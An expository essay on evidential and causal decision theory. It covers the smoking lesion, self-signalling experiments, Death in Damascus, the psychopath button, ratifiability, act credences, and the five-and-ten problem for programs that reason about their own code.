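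The drawback is that the agent may not understand what she is doing. To win a nickel, a self-confident agent would bet her life on a correct description of her credences, even if she thought the description was probably wrong. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that standard theories can't always guide her either. If she doesn't know how confident she is of rain, she can't tell whether either EDT or CDT recommends an even bet on it. This is a fair reply to the demand for perfect guidance. But most people who are a little unsure of their credences can still follow a standard theory approximately, and the nickel bet would make no sense to them.

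Their version of the smoking case, which goes back to Gibbard and Harper in 1978, shows what the proposal adds to the tickle defense. Susan knows she would rather smoke than not, but she doesn't know whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros. Someone offers her a Camel, and accepting it would be evidence that she prefers Camels. She is confident that people who prefer one brand are more likely than those who prefer the other to have a condition that causes cancer, but she can't tell which brand she associates with the condition. In fact, she prefers Camels and thinks that people who do are at greater risk.

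Under standard EDT, Susan shouldn't smoke, although she can't work this out because she doesn't know her own credences. Under self-confident EDT she should smoke, because given her actual preferences, her preferred brand is certain, and accepting the Camel is no further evidence about it. She can work this out even without knowing her preferences, since the same reasoning applies whichever brand she prefers.

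So in self-confident EDT the screening off is part of the theory, and Susan doesn't have to notice her tickle. But conditioning on her preferences removes only the evidence that comes through them. If the gene also weakened her willpower, and this didn't show up in her credences, utilities or available acts, her smoking would still be evidence of the gene. Self-confident EDT therefore answers Lewis's point about agents who can't tell how strong their desires are, but not his point about agents who act on something other than their beliefs and desires.

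### Robots that don't know what they want

*Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes agents that have no access to their own desires. A factory has made two types of robot in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10, and the others value it at −1 because of the cost. A hunter has a list of all the smoke-lovers and will destroy them whether or not they smoke. All the robots value being destroyed at −100.

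One part of each robot holds its beliefs, and another combines those beliefs with its utility function to choose an act. The first part has no information about the utility function and can't observe the second part's calculation. A robot can therefore learn what it wants only from what it does, which rules out the tickle defense.

Suppose the robots follow EDT, except that each has a 1% chance of smoking at random. The robots that aren't smoke-lovers never have a reason to smoke, so they smoke only 1% of the time. If the smoke-lovers also smoked only 1% of the time, smoking would be no evidence of being a smoke-lover, and the smoke-lovers would all want to smoke. If they always smoked, smoking would be almost conclusive evidence that the hunter was coming, and they would all want to abstain.

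They settle between the two, at the rate that makes V the same for both options. This happens when a robot that smokes is 10 percentage points more likely to be a smoke-lover than one that abstains, because the extra risk of destruction then offsets the pleasure of smoking. With these numbers, smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5% of the time. The hunter destroys all of them anyway, so they average about −99.9, compared with −90 if they always smoked. Under CDT, a smoke-lover would smoke, because U is −40 for smoking and −50 for abstaining.

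Choosing a policy in advance would have helped John, the prisoner who paid to make a red light less informative, but according to *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, it doesn't help the robots. A robot already uses its utility function when it chooses a policy, so the policy, like smoking, is evidence about what the robot wants.

This is a clearer problem for EDT than the original smoking case, because the correlation comes from the robots' own EDT calculations rather than other people's habits. But the post admits that a robot like this is badly designed, and not knowing its own type can also lead a robot to the wrong choice under CDT. Suppose there is no hunter, and cigarettes are harmless to smoke-lovers but destroy any other robot that smokes. A smoke-lover that doesn't know its type calculates a U of 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −40 for smoking and 0 for abstaining, so under CDT it gives up a safe 10. Under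 EDT it can do better if smoke-lovers usually smoke and other robots do so only by accident, because smoking is then strong evidence that a robot is a smoke-lover, and V for smoking is about 9. If smoke-lovers usually abstain, smoking is no evidence of a robot's type, and V is also −40.

Conditioning on the robot's actual utility function solves both problems. When there is a hunter, a smoke-lover gets −90 if it smokes and −100 if it abstains. When the cigarettes are dangerous to other robots, it gets 10 if it smokes and 0 if it abstains. So it should smoke in both cases, under the self-confident version of either theory. This suggests that the robots go wrong more by ignoring facts about themselves that their calculations already use than by treating their choices as evidence.

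### Holding on in cold water

People often don't know exactly why they do things, and some experiments suggest that they take advantage of this to get good news about themselves. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Between the two tests, some students were told that an increase in their tolerance was a sign of a long life, and others were told that a decrease was.

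According to *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010), the researchers gave the students a cover story about an inborn heart condition that shortens life, and showed them charts of life expectancy for people with good and bad hearts. After a minute on an exercise bike, the students put their arms back in the water. Most of them held on for longer or shorter than before, whichever supposedly indicated a healthy heart. Changing how long they held on couldn't give them better hearts, just as giving up cigarettes couldn't remove the gene.

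According to the Stanford University News Service, most of the students denied that they had tried to change their result. The few who admitted it were less confident that the test was valid. This fits the tickle defense well. A student who knows that she held on because she wanted a good result has an explanation unrelated to her heart, so her time in the water gives her very little evidence about it. The result can reassure her only if she doesn't notice that she is trying to change it. But so few students admitted trying that the comparison is weak evidence.

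In the paper's other experiment, which was about voting, 315 undergraduates each read one of two theories about which voters would decide an election. According to student notes archived as Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, participants imagined supporting one of two parties with 4 million supporters each, in a country that also had 4 million independents. Under one theory, the parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates and the independents would decide the result. Under the other, the independents would split evenly, and the party that got more of its supporters to vote would win.

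One vote has the same effect on the result under both theories. But if turnout among supporters decides the election, a student's decision to vote is also evidence that people like her will vote, and so that her party will win. Students who read this theory were more likely to say they would vote. According to the notes, they were also more likely to think that their decision would affect other supporters, so some of them may have been following CDT with a mistaken belief about causes. The vote was imaginary, so the result may not carry over to real elections.

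### Paying for good news

Neither experiment shows that people maximize V, because good news is also pleasant in itself. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec include this pleasure in a model of self-signalling, in which people choose acts partly for what the acts reveal about them. Their model adds two kinds of utility:

Total utility = outcome utility + λ × diagnostic utility

Diagnostic utility is how much better or worse someone feels about a hidden trait after seeing what she chose, and λ is the weight she gives it. If she feels as bad about a risk of cancer as the risk deserves, the diagnostic utility of each option in the smoking case is its lift, which is −13.5 for smoking and +6.4 for abstaining. When λ is 0 she ranks the options by U, and when λ is 1 she ranks them by V. She abstains if λ is more than about 0.5.

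The same behavior can also make sense under CDT. If abstaining makes an agent less anxious about cancer, her relief is an effect of abstaining, and a causalist can count it like any other benefit. But an agent who understood why she was abstaining would have no reason to feel relieved. The model allows for relief anyway by separating the process that selects an action from the one that interprets it. The interpreting process has no direct access to the beliefs behind the action, so it uses the action as evidence. In the model, people who know they are abstaining to reassure themselves find the evidence less convincing, but may still do it.

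The philosopher Alfred Mele has a simpler explanation. The students wanted to have healthy hearts, which led them both to try to shift their tolerance and to believe they weren't trying. He thinks no part of them intended the deception. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that whatever shifts a student's tolerance must register both how long she would naturally hold on and how long she needs to, so it does more than interpret evidence in a biased way.

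Later studies found the same combination of shifting and denial. In one experiment in *Effort denial in self-deception* (Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman, 2014), women changed how much pain they tolerated when they believed it would indicate the future quality of their skin, but their ratings of their own effort suggested the opposite. The pattern appeared again when people searched for hidden pictures and believed that their performance reflected their self-control. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that people are unsure how much of their behavior they freely choose and how much comes from factors outside their control, and that they attribute more to one or the other as it suits them.

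Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, describe this in causal terms. People intervene on their own behavior but treat it as something they merely observed, which lets them draw conclusions about its usual causes. Sloman and colleagues argue that people can do this only when the situation is vague enough for either description to seem plausible. They tested the idea in four experiments on tracking dots.

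What a choice reveals also depends on the alternatives. Choosing an apple over a cookie is a sign of self-control, but choosing it from a selection of healthy foods isn't. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe unpublished work by Dhar and Wertenbroch on how much people would pay for healthy and indulgent foods. People would pay relatively more for a healthy food when the selection also included indulgent ones, and relatively more for an indulgent food when everything else was indulgent too and choosing it therefore revealed nothing bad about them.

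## Predictors that punish or reward the option chosen

In Newcomb's problem and the smoking case, the agent's choice is evidence about her situation but not about which option has the better effects. The driver's choice, however, was evidence about which road was better. A predictor can also make an agent's choice evidence about which option is better, and he can make it count for or against the option she chooses.

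### Death in Damascus

In a problem that Gibbard and Harper discussed in 1978, an agent learns that Death has an appointment with her tomorrow. She can stay in Aleppo or go to Damascus. Death has already predicted where she will be, and he will be waiting there. Suppose his predictions are right 90% of the time, survival is worth 100 to her and dying is worth 0:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
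|---|---|---|
| Stays in Aleppo | 0 | 100 |
| Goes to Damascus | 100 | 0 |

She survives only if Death was wrong, so V is 10 for both cities. To calculate U, let x be her act credence for staying in Aleppo. The probability that Death is there is 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), or 0.1 + 0.8x. This gives:

U(Aleppo) = 90 − 80x, so L(Aleppo) = −80(1 − x)

U(Damascus) = 10 + 80x, so L(Damascus) = −80x

| Act credence for Aleppo | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) | L(Aleppo) | L(Damascus) |
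|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 74 | 26 | −64 | −16 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | −40 | −40 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 82 | −8 | −72 |

Both lifts are negative, because choosing either city is evidence that the other is safer. The agent is in the same position as AE, the driver who usually takes the wrong road.

The lifts cancel only if she is equally likely to choose either city, in which case EDT and CDT both permit either one. But she still can't settle on a city, because leaning towards either one makes the other look better. As she leans towards Aleppo, for example, x rises, and if she becomes certain that she will choose it, U is 10 for Aleppo and 90 for Damascus.

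V is 10 for both cities whatever she expects to do, so EDT always permits either. Simple CDT, which uses only her present credences, recommends the city she thinks she is less likely to choose. *Tournament Decision Theory* objects that someone who expects to stay in Aleppo because she is lazy shouldn't treat her laziness as a reason to go to Damascus.

### The psychopath button

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan described a problem in which only one option is strong evidence against itself. Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Suppose that killing all psychopaths is worth 10 to him if he isn't one, and that dying is worth −100:

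| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Presses | −100 | 10 |
| Doesn't press | 0 | 0 |

Paul now thinks there is a 0.05 chance that he is a psychopath. Given that he presses, the chance is 0.95. So:

U(press) = 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × 10 = 4.5

V(press) = 0.95 × (−100) + 0.05 × 10 = −94.5

Not pressing is worth 0 on either calculation, so simple CDT recommends pressing. But once Paul has decided to press, U for pressing falls to −94.5 as well. The lifts are −99 for pressing and 0 for not pressing.

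Egan thought it would be irrational for Paul to press. *Egan and Agents* reports that in informal polls, philosophers without training in decision theory strongly agreed. It also turns Lewis's comparison with an ostrich against CDT, because if Paul pressed, he would be ignoring the news that pressing will probably kill him.

Unlike the news that a one-boxer gets, this news is about what the act itself will cause.

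*Smokers and psychos* argues that if CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, it is right about Egan's cases too. Simple CDT treats them alike, since it weights the states by their present probabilities in both. But someone can favor two-boxing solely because it pays more whatever the box contains. That reason doesn't apply to the button case, where pressing is slightly better in one state and far worse in the other.

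### A friendly predictor

A predictor can also reward the agent for doing what he expected. Suppose he put $100 in box A if he predicted that she would take A, or $120 in box B if he predicted that she would take B, and left the other box empty. He is right 90% of the time. V is then 90 for A and 108 for B. If x is now her act credence for A, U(A) is 10 + 80x and U(B) is 108 − 96x:

| Act credence for A | U(A) | U(B) | L(A) | L(B) |
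|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26 | 88.8 | 64 | 19.2 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 48 |
| 0.8 | 74 | 31.2 | 16 | 76.8 |

Both lifts are positive, as they were for the driver with a hunch. She should take B under EDT, but under simple CDT she should take B if x is below about 0.56 and A if x is higher. A causalist who starts out expecting to take A therefore has a reason to take it, and people who take A average $90 instead of $108.

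In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden (2015) examine theories that say what a person ought to do, given her beliefs, can depend on what she believes she will do. They call this Decision Dependence. Believing that she will take a box supports taking it in the friendly predictor case, while believing that she will go to a city counts against going there in Death in Damascus.

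A self-reinforcing belief can support a very poor choice. Suppose the prize in box A is only $20, and the agent is certain that she will take A. U is then 18 for A and 12 for B, so simple CDT recommends A, although people who take B average $108. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* attributes to Hare and Hedden the argument that an agent sometimes has to give a low credence to taking a manifestly bad option, or the theory will give the wrong result. In this example, simple CDT recommends B only if her act credence for A is below about 0.95.

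*Tournament Decision Theory* points out that the same dependence can arise without any uncertainty. Suppose someone adopting one of two children wants to do what is best for her own child. Whichever child she adopts, the adoption may well be best for that child. Her choice determines which child is hers rather than providing evidence about it.

### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey proposed that a rational choice must be ratifiable. An option is ratifiable if it still has the highest causal expected utility once the agent supposes that she has decided on it. In symbols, A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B:

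U(A, supposing she has decided on A) ≥ U(B, supposing she has decided on A)

The next table applies this test to the three problems. For the button, it uses an assumed probability of 0.01 that Paul is a psychopath given that he doesn't press.

| Decision | U of the option decided on | U of the alternative | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 10 | 90 | No |
| Go to Damascus | 10 | 90 | No |
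| Press the button | −94.5 | 0 | No |
| Don't press | 0 | 8.9 | No |
| Take box A ($100) | 90 | 12 | Yes |
| Take box B ($120) | 108 | 10 | Yes |

Only two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, so the requirement gives the causalist's answer. It is less helpful in these three problems, because it rules out both cities and both of Paul's options and permits both of the friendly predictor's boxes.

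Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, objects that Paul does have a rational option, because he can leave the button alone. We could drop the requirement whenever no option meets it, but *Tournament Decision Theory* notes that a rule that then permits every option would permit pressing the button.

### Deliberating until the options tie

Simple CDT uses the agent's initial credences about which act they will choose, but a causalist can let those credences change during deliberation by using Skyrms's model with U in place of V.

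Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, describes how it works. At each step the agent calculates the value of the status quo, which is the average of her options' U values weighted by her act credences. She then raises her credence in options that are better than the status quo and lowers it in options that are worse. One rule for this, which works when all the utilities are positive, is:

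New credence in A = old credence in A × U(A) / value of the status quo

Suppose the agent in Death in Damascus begins with a credence of 0.8 in staying in Aleppo:

| Step | Credence in Aleppo | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 26 | 74 |
| 1 | 0.584 | 43.3 | 56.7 |
| 2 | 0.517 | 48.6 | 51.4 |
| 3 | 0.503 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

Her credence approaches 0.5, where the two cities tie and she has no reason to revise it further. Joyce calls this an equilibrium. With the friendly predictor, the same rule moves her credence away from a tie. She becomes certain that she will take A if her initial credence in A is above about 0.56, and certain that she will take B if it is below that. Her initial credence can therefore still lead her to the smaller prize after she deliberates.

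Joyce uses the model to deny that CDT recommends pressing the button. On his view, CDT specifies how an agent should evaluate her options at each moment, but she should act on that evaluation only if it reflects all her evidence about what the options would cause, including evidence about what she is likely to do. The evaluation must also be compatible with her being confident that she will choose an option with the highest U.

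Paul's first evaluation fails both conditions. If his probability of being a psychopath, conditional on pressing, is 0.95, his overall probability of being one can be 0.05 only if he gives himself at most a 5.3% chance of pressing. So pressing looks good only because he doesn't expect to do it. Once he notices that pressing has the higher U, he should become more confident that he will press, and therefore more confident that he is a psychopath. The options tie when his probability of being a psychopath is 1/11. If the conditional probabilities stay at 0.95 for pressing and 0.01 for not pressing, this happens when his credence that he will press is about 0.086.

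Joyce says an agent in equilibrium may rationally take any option to which she still gives some credence. Paul may therefore press, even though he leans heavily against it. Joyce writes that "Decision theory evaluates states of mind, not actions!", so Paul can get no further guidance from the theory.

Even which way someone leans can depend on how the model works. In Joyce's main example, another of Egan's cases, a would-be assassin aims at a king. In her population, 30% of people have a brain lesion that makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 70% would shoot, and they would miss. Of those without it, 10% would shoot, and they would hit. Killing the king is worth 10, missing −10 and not shooting 0.

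U is 4 for shooting at first, and the options tie when her probability of having the lesion reaches 0.5. She can get there in two ways:

| What she keeps fixed | Credence in shooting at the tie |
|---|---|
| The probability of the lesion given each act (0.75 if she shoots, 0.125 if she doesn't) | 0.6 |
| The probability of shooting given the lesion (0.7) or no lesion (0.1) | 0.4 |

In the first case, she treats her growing inclination to shoot as a fact about herself that the population statistics don't cover. In the second, she assumes the lesion affects her as it affects everyone else. Joyce prefers the second approach, which leaves her leaning against shooting, but admits he has no principled argument against the first.

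### Regret, and a coin that Death can't predict

The options tie only until the agent picks one. If Paul presses, he gains new evidence that he is a psychopath, and he will wish he hadn't pressed. Joyce accepts this, but argues that regret can't rule out an option when every option would lead to regret. Joyce adds that if the correlation between being a psychopath and the way Paul picks isn't causal, a causalist should ignore the evidence from his pick.

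This answers a strict rule against choices one will regret, but not the complaint that Paul would regret pressing much more than refraining. If he presses, he can expect to lose 94.5 compared with leaving the button alone, whereas if he leaves it alone, he can expect to miss out on only 8.9. The two acts have the same U at the tie because Paul isn't yet using the evidence that either act would give him.

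*Tournament Decision Theory* makes a similar objection with a version of Death in Damascus in which the agent's friends and family live in Aleppo, so she would rather die there than alone in Damascus:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 |
| Goes to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 |

If Death is almost never wrong, V is about 100 for Aleppo and 0 for Damascus, so EDT recommends staying in Aleppo. Simple CDT permits staying only if her credence that she will stay is 0.55 or less. Deliberation brings that credence to 0.55, where simple CDT permits either option. But it seems clear that she should stay.

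The paper also asks whether an equilibrium answers the right question, since the agent wanted to know what to do, not how confident to be that she will do it. Joyce can reply by adopting the philosopher David Velleman's view that deciding is forming a self-fulfilling belief about what one will do. A credence divided between options would then be a kind of decision.

Deciding to toss a coin is a separate option. Arif Ahmed has described a version of Death in Damascus in which the agent can pay a small fee to choose the city using a coin whose result Death can't predict. With the figures used earlier and a fee of 1, V is 49 for using the coin and 10 for choosing either city directly. An agent who follows EDT would pay up to 40 to use the coin.

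A causalist would refuse to pay for the coin. However likely she thinks it is that Death is in Aleppo, at least one city has a U of 50 or more, while using the coin has a U of 49. Using the coin isn't ratifiable either, since one of the cities still looks better once she has decided to use it. Yet half of those who use the coin survive, compared with a tenth of those who choose for themselves.

Causalists could answer, as they do in Newcomb's problem, that the survivors' success doesn't show that they chose well. But that answer is stronger in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing pays more whatever the predictor did, than it is here, where each city is a worse choice than the coin if Death is waiting there.

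### Comparing options within each state

Wedgwood agrees with Egan about the button and with causalists about Newcomb's problem, and combines parts of EDT and CDT to get both answers.

Wedgwood takes the use of conditional probabilities from EDT and defends it by analogy with belief. Someone's evidence might make it almost certain that it is raining and that she doesn't believe it is raining. She still shouldn't believe this combined claim, because believing it would make it false. So whether she should believe a claim depends on how probable it is supposing that she believes it. Wedgwood thinks a choice should likewise depend on what is probable supposing that she makes it.

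From CDT he takes the idea that an agent should ignore how good her situation is. In *The Lord of the Rings*, Frodo wishes he lived in better times, and Gandalf replies that we can decide only what to do with the time we have. Wedgwood concludes that only the differences between options within the same state should matter. When there are two options, let b(K) be their average utility in state K:

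Score(A) = the sum, over every K, of P(K | A) × [u(A, K) − b(K)]

Subtracting b(K) removes the evidence about whether the agent's situation is good or bad. It keeps the evidence about which option is better. With 90% accuracy for all the predictors, and the earlier figures for Paul, the scores are:

| Problem | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box: −500 | Both boxes: 500 |
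| Death in Damascus | Aleppo: −40 | Damascus: −40 |
| Psychopath button | Press: −47.25 | Don't press: −4.45 |
| Friendly predictor | Box A: 39 | Box B: 49 |

It matters that b(K) is halfway between the utilities of the two options. If it were the worse option's utility, pressing and not pressing would tie at zero in a version of the button case where each choice made Paul certain about himself. The $100 and $120 boxes would tie under a perfect predictor if b(K) were the better option's utility.

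We can now compare the theories:

| Theory | Death in Damascus | Psychopath button | Friendly predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Either city | Don't press | Box B |
| Simple CDT | The city she thinks she is less likely to choose | Press | A if her credence in A is above 0.56, B if it is below |
| CDT, ratifiable options only | Neither city | Neither option | The same as simple CDT |
| Deliberational CDT | Either city, from a credence of 0.5 | Either option, from a credence of about 0.09 in pressing | A if she starts above 0.56, B if she starts below |
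| Wedgwood's theory | Either city | Don't press | Box B |

Wedgwood's theory agrees with EDT on all three, but the two theories can disagree even when neither option is better in every state. In Wedgwood's example, an almost perfect predictor put $100 in the left box and $120 in the right if he expected the agent to take the left. If he expected her to take the right, he put $1,000 in the left box and $500 in the right.

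EDT recommends the right box, since people who take it almost always get $500. Wedgwood recommends the left, because someone who takes it gets $100 and could have had only $20 more, while someone who takes the right box could have had $500 more. He reports that many of the philosophers he asked disagreed with him.

*Tournament Decision Theory* separates the two kinds of evidence even more sharply with a case about a friendly predictor. If he predicted that the agent would take box A, he put $10,000 in it. If he predicted B, he put $1,000 in B and paid $1,000,000 into her bank account yesterday. EDT recommends B because taking B is evidence that she has the million. Wedgwood's scores favor A, because A is better than B by $10,000 if he predicted A, while B is better than A by only $1,000 if he predicted B. The million doesn't affect this comparison, since if he paid it, she keeps it whichever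 box she takes. The paper also mentions a view on which both choices are rational, and suggests that the theory could allow this by permitting any ratifiable option.

Wedgwood's approach is harder to apply to three or more options. If b(K) averages everything the agent could do, it includes many absurd options, such as giving all her money to a politician she despises. Wedgwood shows that including them could reverse the choice between the left and right boxes. *Tournament Decision Theory* gives an example in which adding a third city, worse than Damascus wherever Death is, changes the best choice from Aleppo to Damascus.

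Wedgwood would avoid both results by first excluding any option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, and any option that the agent is virtually certain she won't choose. The second exclusion reintroduces act credences, which his formula for two options didn't need.

His theory would still break a principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, according to which adding an option shouldn't change how the others rank against each other. In his example there are three boxes and two states:

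| Box | Contents in state 1 | Contents in state 2 | Probability of state 2 if she takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $900 | 0.9 |
| B | $2,000 | $0 | 0.9 |
| C | $0 | $1,800 | 0.1 |

When she has only two of these boxes to choose from, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. When all three are available, C is never worse than A and sometimes better, so she should rule out A and take B. Without C, she should have taken A. Wedgwood replies that a choice with C available is a different situation, and that a theory of rational choice needs to rank options only within the situation the agent is in. This follows from his view that only comparisons among the available options matter, but anyone who expects an option to have a fixed value will find it hard to accept.

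### Can a deliberator predict her own choice?

CDT can't give an answer in these problems unless the agent has act credences, or other credences that imply them. Some philosophers think she can't rationally have act credences while she is deliberating.

Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes predicting that you will lose a match from deciding to throw it. You expect to lose in both cases, but in different senses of "expect". The philosopher Isaac Levi held that you cannot predict what you will choose while you are deliberating about it, and Wolfgang Spohn thought it absurd to assign probabilities to actions you can take or not as you please.

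Frank Ramsey held that what a person chooses now is irrelevant, from her own point of view, to anything in the past, although it can be a sign of the past to other people or to herself later. According to Huw Price, whom Hájek quotes, Judea Pearl thinks that there is evidence about how people will choose but that they should ignore it when choosing. Price goes further and says that, from the agent's own point of view, there is no such evidence.

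Ramsey's claim would remove the difficulty in Death in Damascus. The agent would give the same probability to Death being in Aleppo whether she supposed that she would stay or go, so both lifts would be zero. But nine in ten people who make this choice die, and she has no reason to think she is an exception.

Stern makes the same point about Newcomb's problem and describes a possible response for someone who thinks of choices as interventions. The response is that a choice is genuine only if it is independent of the other factors in the problem, and that the rules of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should choose as if her choice were genuine, even if she doubts that it is.

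Stern's example of "exotic" evidence shows that even a free choice can be evidence about something it doesn't cause. An oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking during pregnancy can cause this, and so can a genetic condition that is more dangerous for the baby. If she smokes, smoking might explain the low weight, so the condition becomes less likely. Smoking can't change the baby's genes, but her choice is evidence about them because she already knows that one of its possible effects will occur.

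Stern tries to rescue the interventionist view by requiring that every option have the same objective chance just before a genuine choice. This would make choices uninformative in the way Ramsey wanted, but it would also rule out genuine choice for anyone whose upbringing or character makes one option more likely.

### The betting argument

The best-known argument against act credences uses bets. On one traditional view, someone's credence in a claim is her fair betting rate. If she thinks there is a 70% chance of rain, she should be willing to pay up to 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains.

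Spohn and Levi argue that this doesn't work for a bet on one's own act. Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white by an amount worth $2 to her:

- A bet pays $1 if she orders red. She would pay any price below $1, because she can order red and be sure of a profit.
- A bet pays $1 if she orders white. She wouldn't pay anything, because winning it would mean giving up the red wine.
- A bet costs $2 and pays $5 if she orders white. She would buy it and order white, because her $3 profit is worth more to her than the red wine.

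Her betting rate is 1 for red and 0 for white when the stakes are small, and only the possible profit matters when they are larger. How likely she thought she was to order red makes no difference in either case. Levi concludes that betting rates for one's own options reduce to 0 and 1, and Spohn concludes that no fair rate exists. If credences are betting rates, she can't have a credence of 0.6 in ordering red.

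Hájek rejects the premise that credences are betting rates, because it fails whenever placing a bet affects the thing one is betting on. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if someone offered him a million dollars for doing so, he would probably lie awake worrying. A bet on one's own choice likewise affects that choice. He adds that Spohn never mentions deliberation in his argument, so the argument would also rule out credences about choices that one isn't yet considering.

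The reply seems right, because the bet on white wine gives the diner a new reason to order white. We therefore can't infer from her response to the bet how likely she was to order white before anyone offered it.

### Do act credences have any use?

Levi also argues that a rational agent who can predict her choices must be certain that she will choose rationally, so she can regard only rational options as possible. If an option is available only when she regards it as possible, then every available option is rational, and the rules of choice have nothing to exclude.

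Hájek answers that rational people needn't be certain of their own rationality. Even someone who is certain that she will choose the best option may not yet know which one it is. And being certain that she won't order white wine doesn't make her unable to order it.

Spohn also argued that act credences have no role in choosing, and that an agent should take whichever act she likes best, however likely she is to take it. This is true of many decisions, but not of Death in Damascus under CDT. In that case, U depends on where Death is likely to be, which depends on where the agent is likely to go. Skyrms's model also consists largely of changes in act credences.

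Hájek thinks the ban would affect much more than act credences. Suppose he is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence about where he will go, he can't have one about whether she will worry either. The ban also implies that his credences about his choice disappear when he starts deliberating and return when he finishes, without his learning anything that would justify either change.

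Price has argued that an agent's special authority over her acts overrides any prediction. Hájek replies that this authority would give her better grounds for a credence than onlookers have. More recently, Price has suggested that deliberators may have credences about their own acts, but that these don't guide their decisions in the usual way. Hájek welcomes this as a retreat, but asks what a credence is if it doesn't do what credences normally do.

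On Joyce's intermediate view, an agent can have act credences, but her beliefs about what she will do are self-fulfilling, so evidence about her past habits shouldn't settle what she ought to do now. By deciding to leave, the lazy agent in Aleppo can make it false that she will probably stay. This is a good reason to go beyond her first evaluation, where simple CDT stops. But it doesn't help her escape Death, who predicts the choices of people who overcome their laziness as reliably as everyone else's.

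Choices can still be evidence even if Spohn and Levi are right. An agent with no credence about where she will go can still think that Death is 90% likely to be in Aleppo if she stays there. Conditional credences like this are enough to calculate V and to apply Wedgwood's formula for two options.

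## An agent that reasons about its own program

An agent can calculate V without act credences, but not for an option she is certain she won't take. People are rarely that certain, but a computer program may have access to its own code and be able to prove what it will do before doing it. Such proofs can lead it to take the worse of two options, even when it knows everything about the problem.

### The five-and-ten problem

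Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a program that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the code of its surroundings, which pay out whatever it takes. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of this form, where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10:

If the program takes $5, it gets x, and if it takes $10, it gets y.

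If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10.

The fact that taking $10 pays more doesn't rule out such a proof, because "if" has a weaker meaning in formal logic than in ordinary English. "If A, then B" rules out only the case where A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. If the program takes $5, then "if it takes $10, it gets $0" and "if it takes $10, it gets $1 million" are both true.

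The program could therefore prove that taking $10 yields $0, and take $5 because of the proof. The statement it proved would then be true, but only because the program didn't take $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof.

### Löb's theorem

The program's proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, so statements in PA can be about what a program does, or about what is provable in PA. Write □P for "P is provable in PA". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if PA contains a proof of "if P is provable, then P is true", it also contains a proof of P. In symbols:

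□(□P → P) → □P

This is surprising, because it seems we should be able to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for any P. To see why the theorem holds, suppose PA contains a proof of □P → P, and add "P is false" to PA as an axiom. In the larger system we can prove that P isn't provable in PA. This amounts to proving that the larger system is consistent, because a contradiction in it would give us a proof of P in PA. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind contains a proof of its own consistency. So the larger system is inconsistent, which means P is provable in PA.

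Now let P be "if the program takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. If the program searches for long enough, it finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take $10, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. We can carry out this reasoning in PA, because it uses only the code.
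5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The program finds the proof and takes $5.

More thinking won't correct the mistake, because the proof is valid.

Demski and Garrabrant admit the example is slightly rigged, since the program takes $10 by default and only a proof in favor of $5 can change that. They also consider a program that searches for proofs about the two payoffs, shortest first, and acts on the first one it finds. This program takes $10 here, because the proof of the actual payoffs is very short. But if the environment's code is more complicated and does the same thing, that proof gets longer while the spurious proof stays almost the same length, so the program may find the spurious one first.

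Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, points out that this kind of program must also know its search order. Otherwise it can't infer from "there is a proof" that "I will find that proof before any other about the same action". If it could always make this inference, it could also prove by the same argument that it takes $10, and Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent.

### Actions with little or no probability

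Agents that use probabilities have a similar problem. If an agent is certain that it won't do A, calculating P(K | A) means dividing zero by zero, so V(A) is undefined.

U(A) isn't straightforward either, because the facts that a program's choice can't affect include its code, which already determines what it does. u(A, K) is then the payoff on the supposition that the program does something its code rules out. Demski and Garrabrant call such suppositions counterlogicals and say most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning can't handle them.

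Hardware can fail, so a real agent may never be completely certain of its actions. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that giving an action a tiny probability makes V defined but not necessarily sensible. They imagine an agent that will take its best action only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. If it takes this action, it has almost certainly been damaged, so it would pay a lot to have itself reset. The correlation between the action and the damage reflects what could cause the agent to take the action, which is irrelevant to how good the action is.

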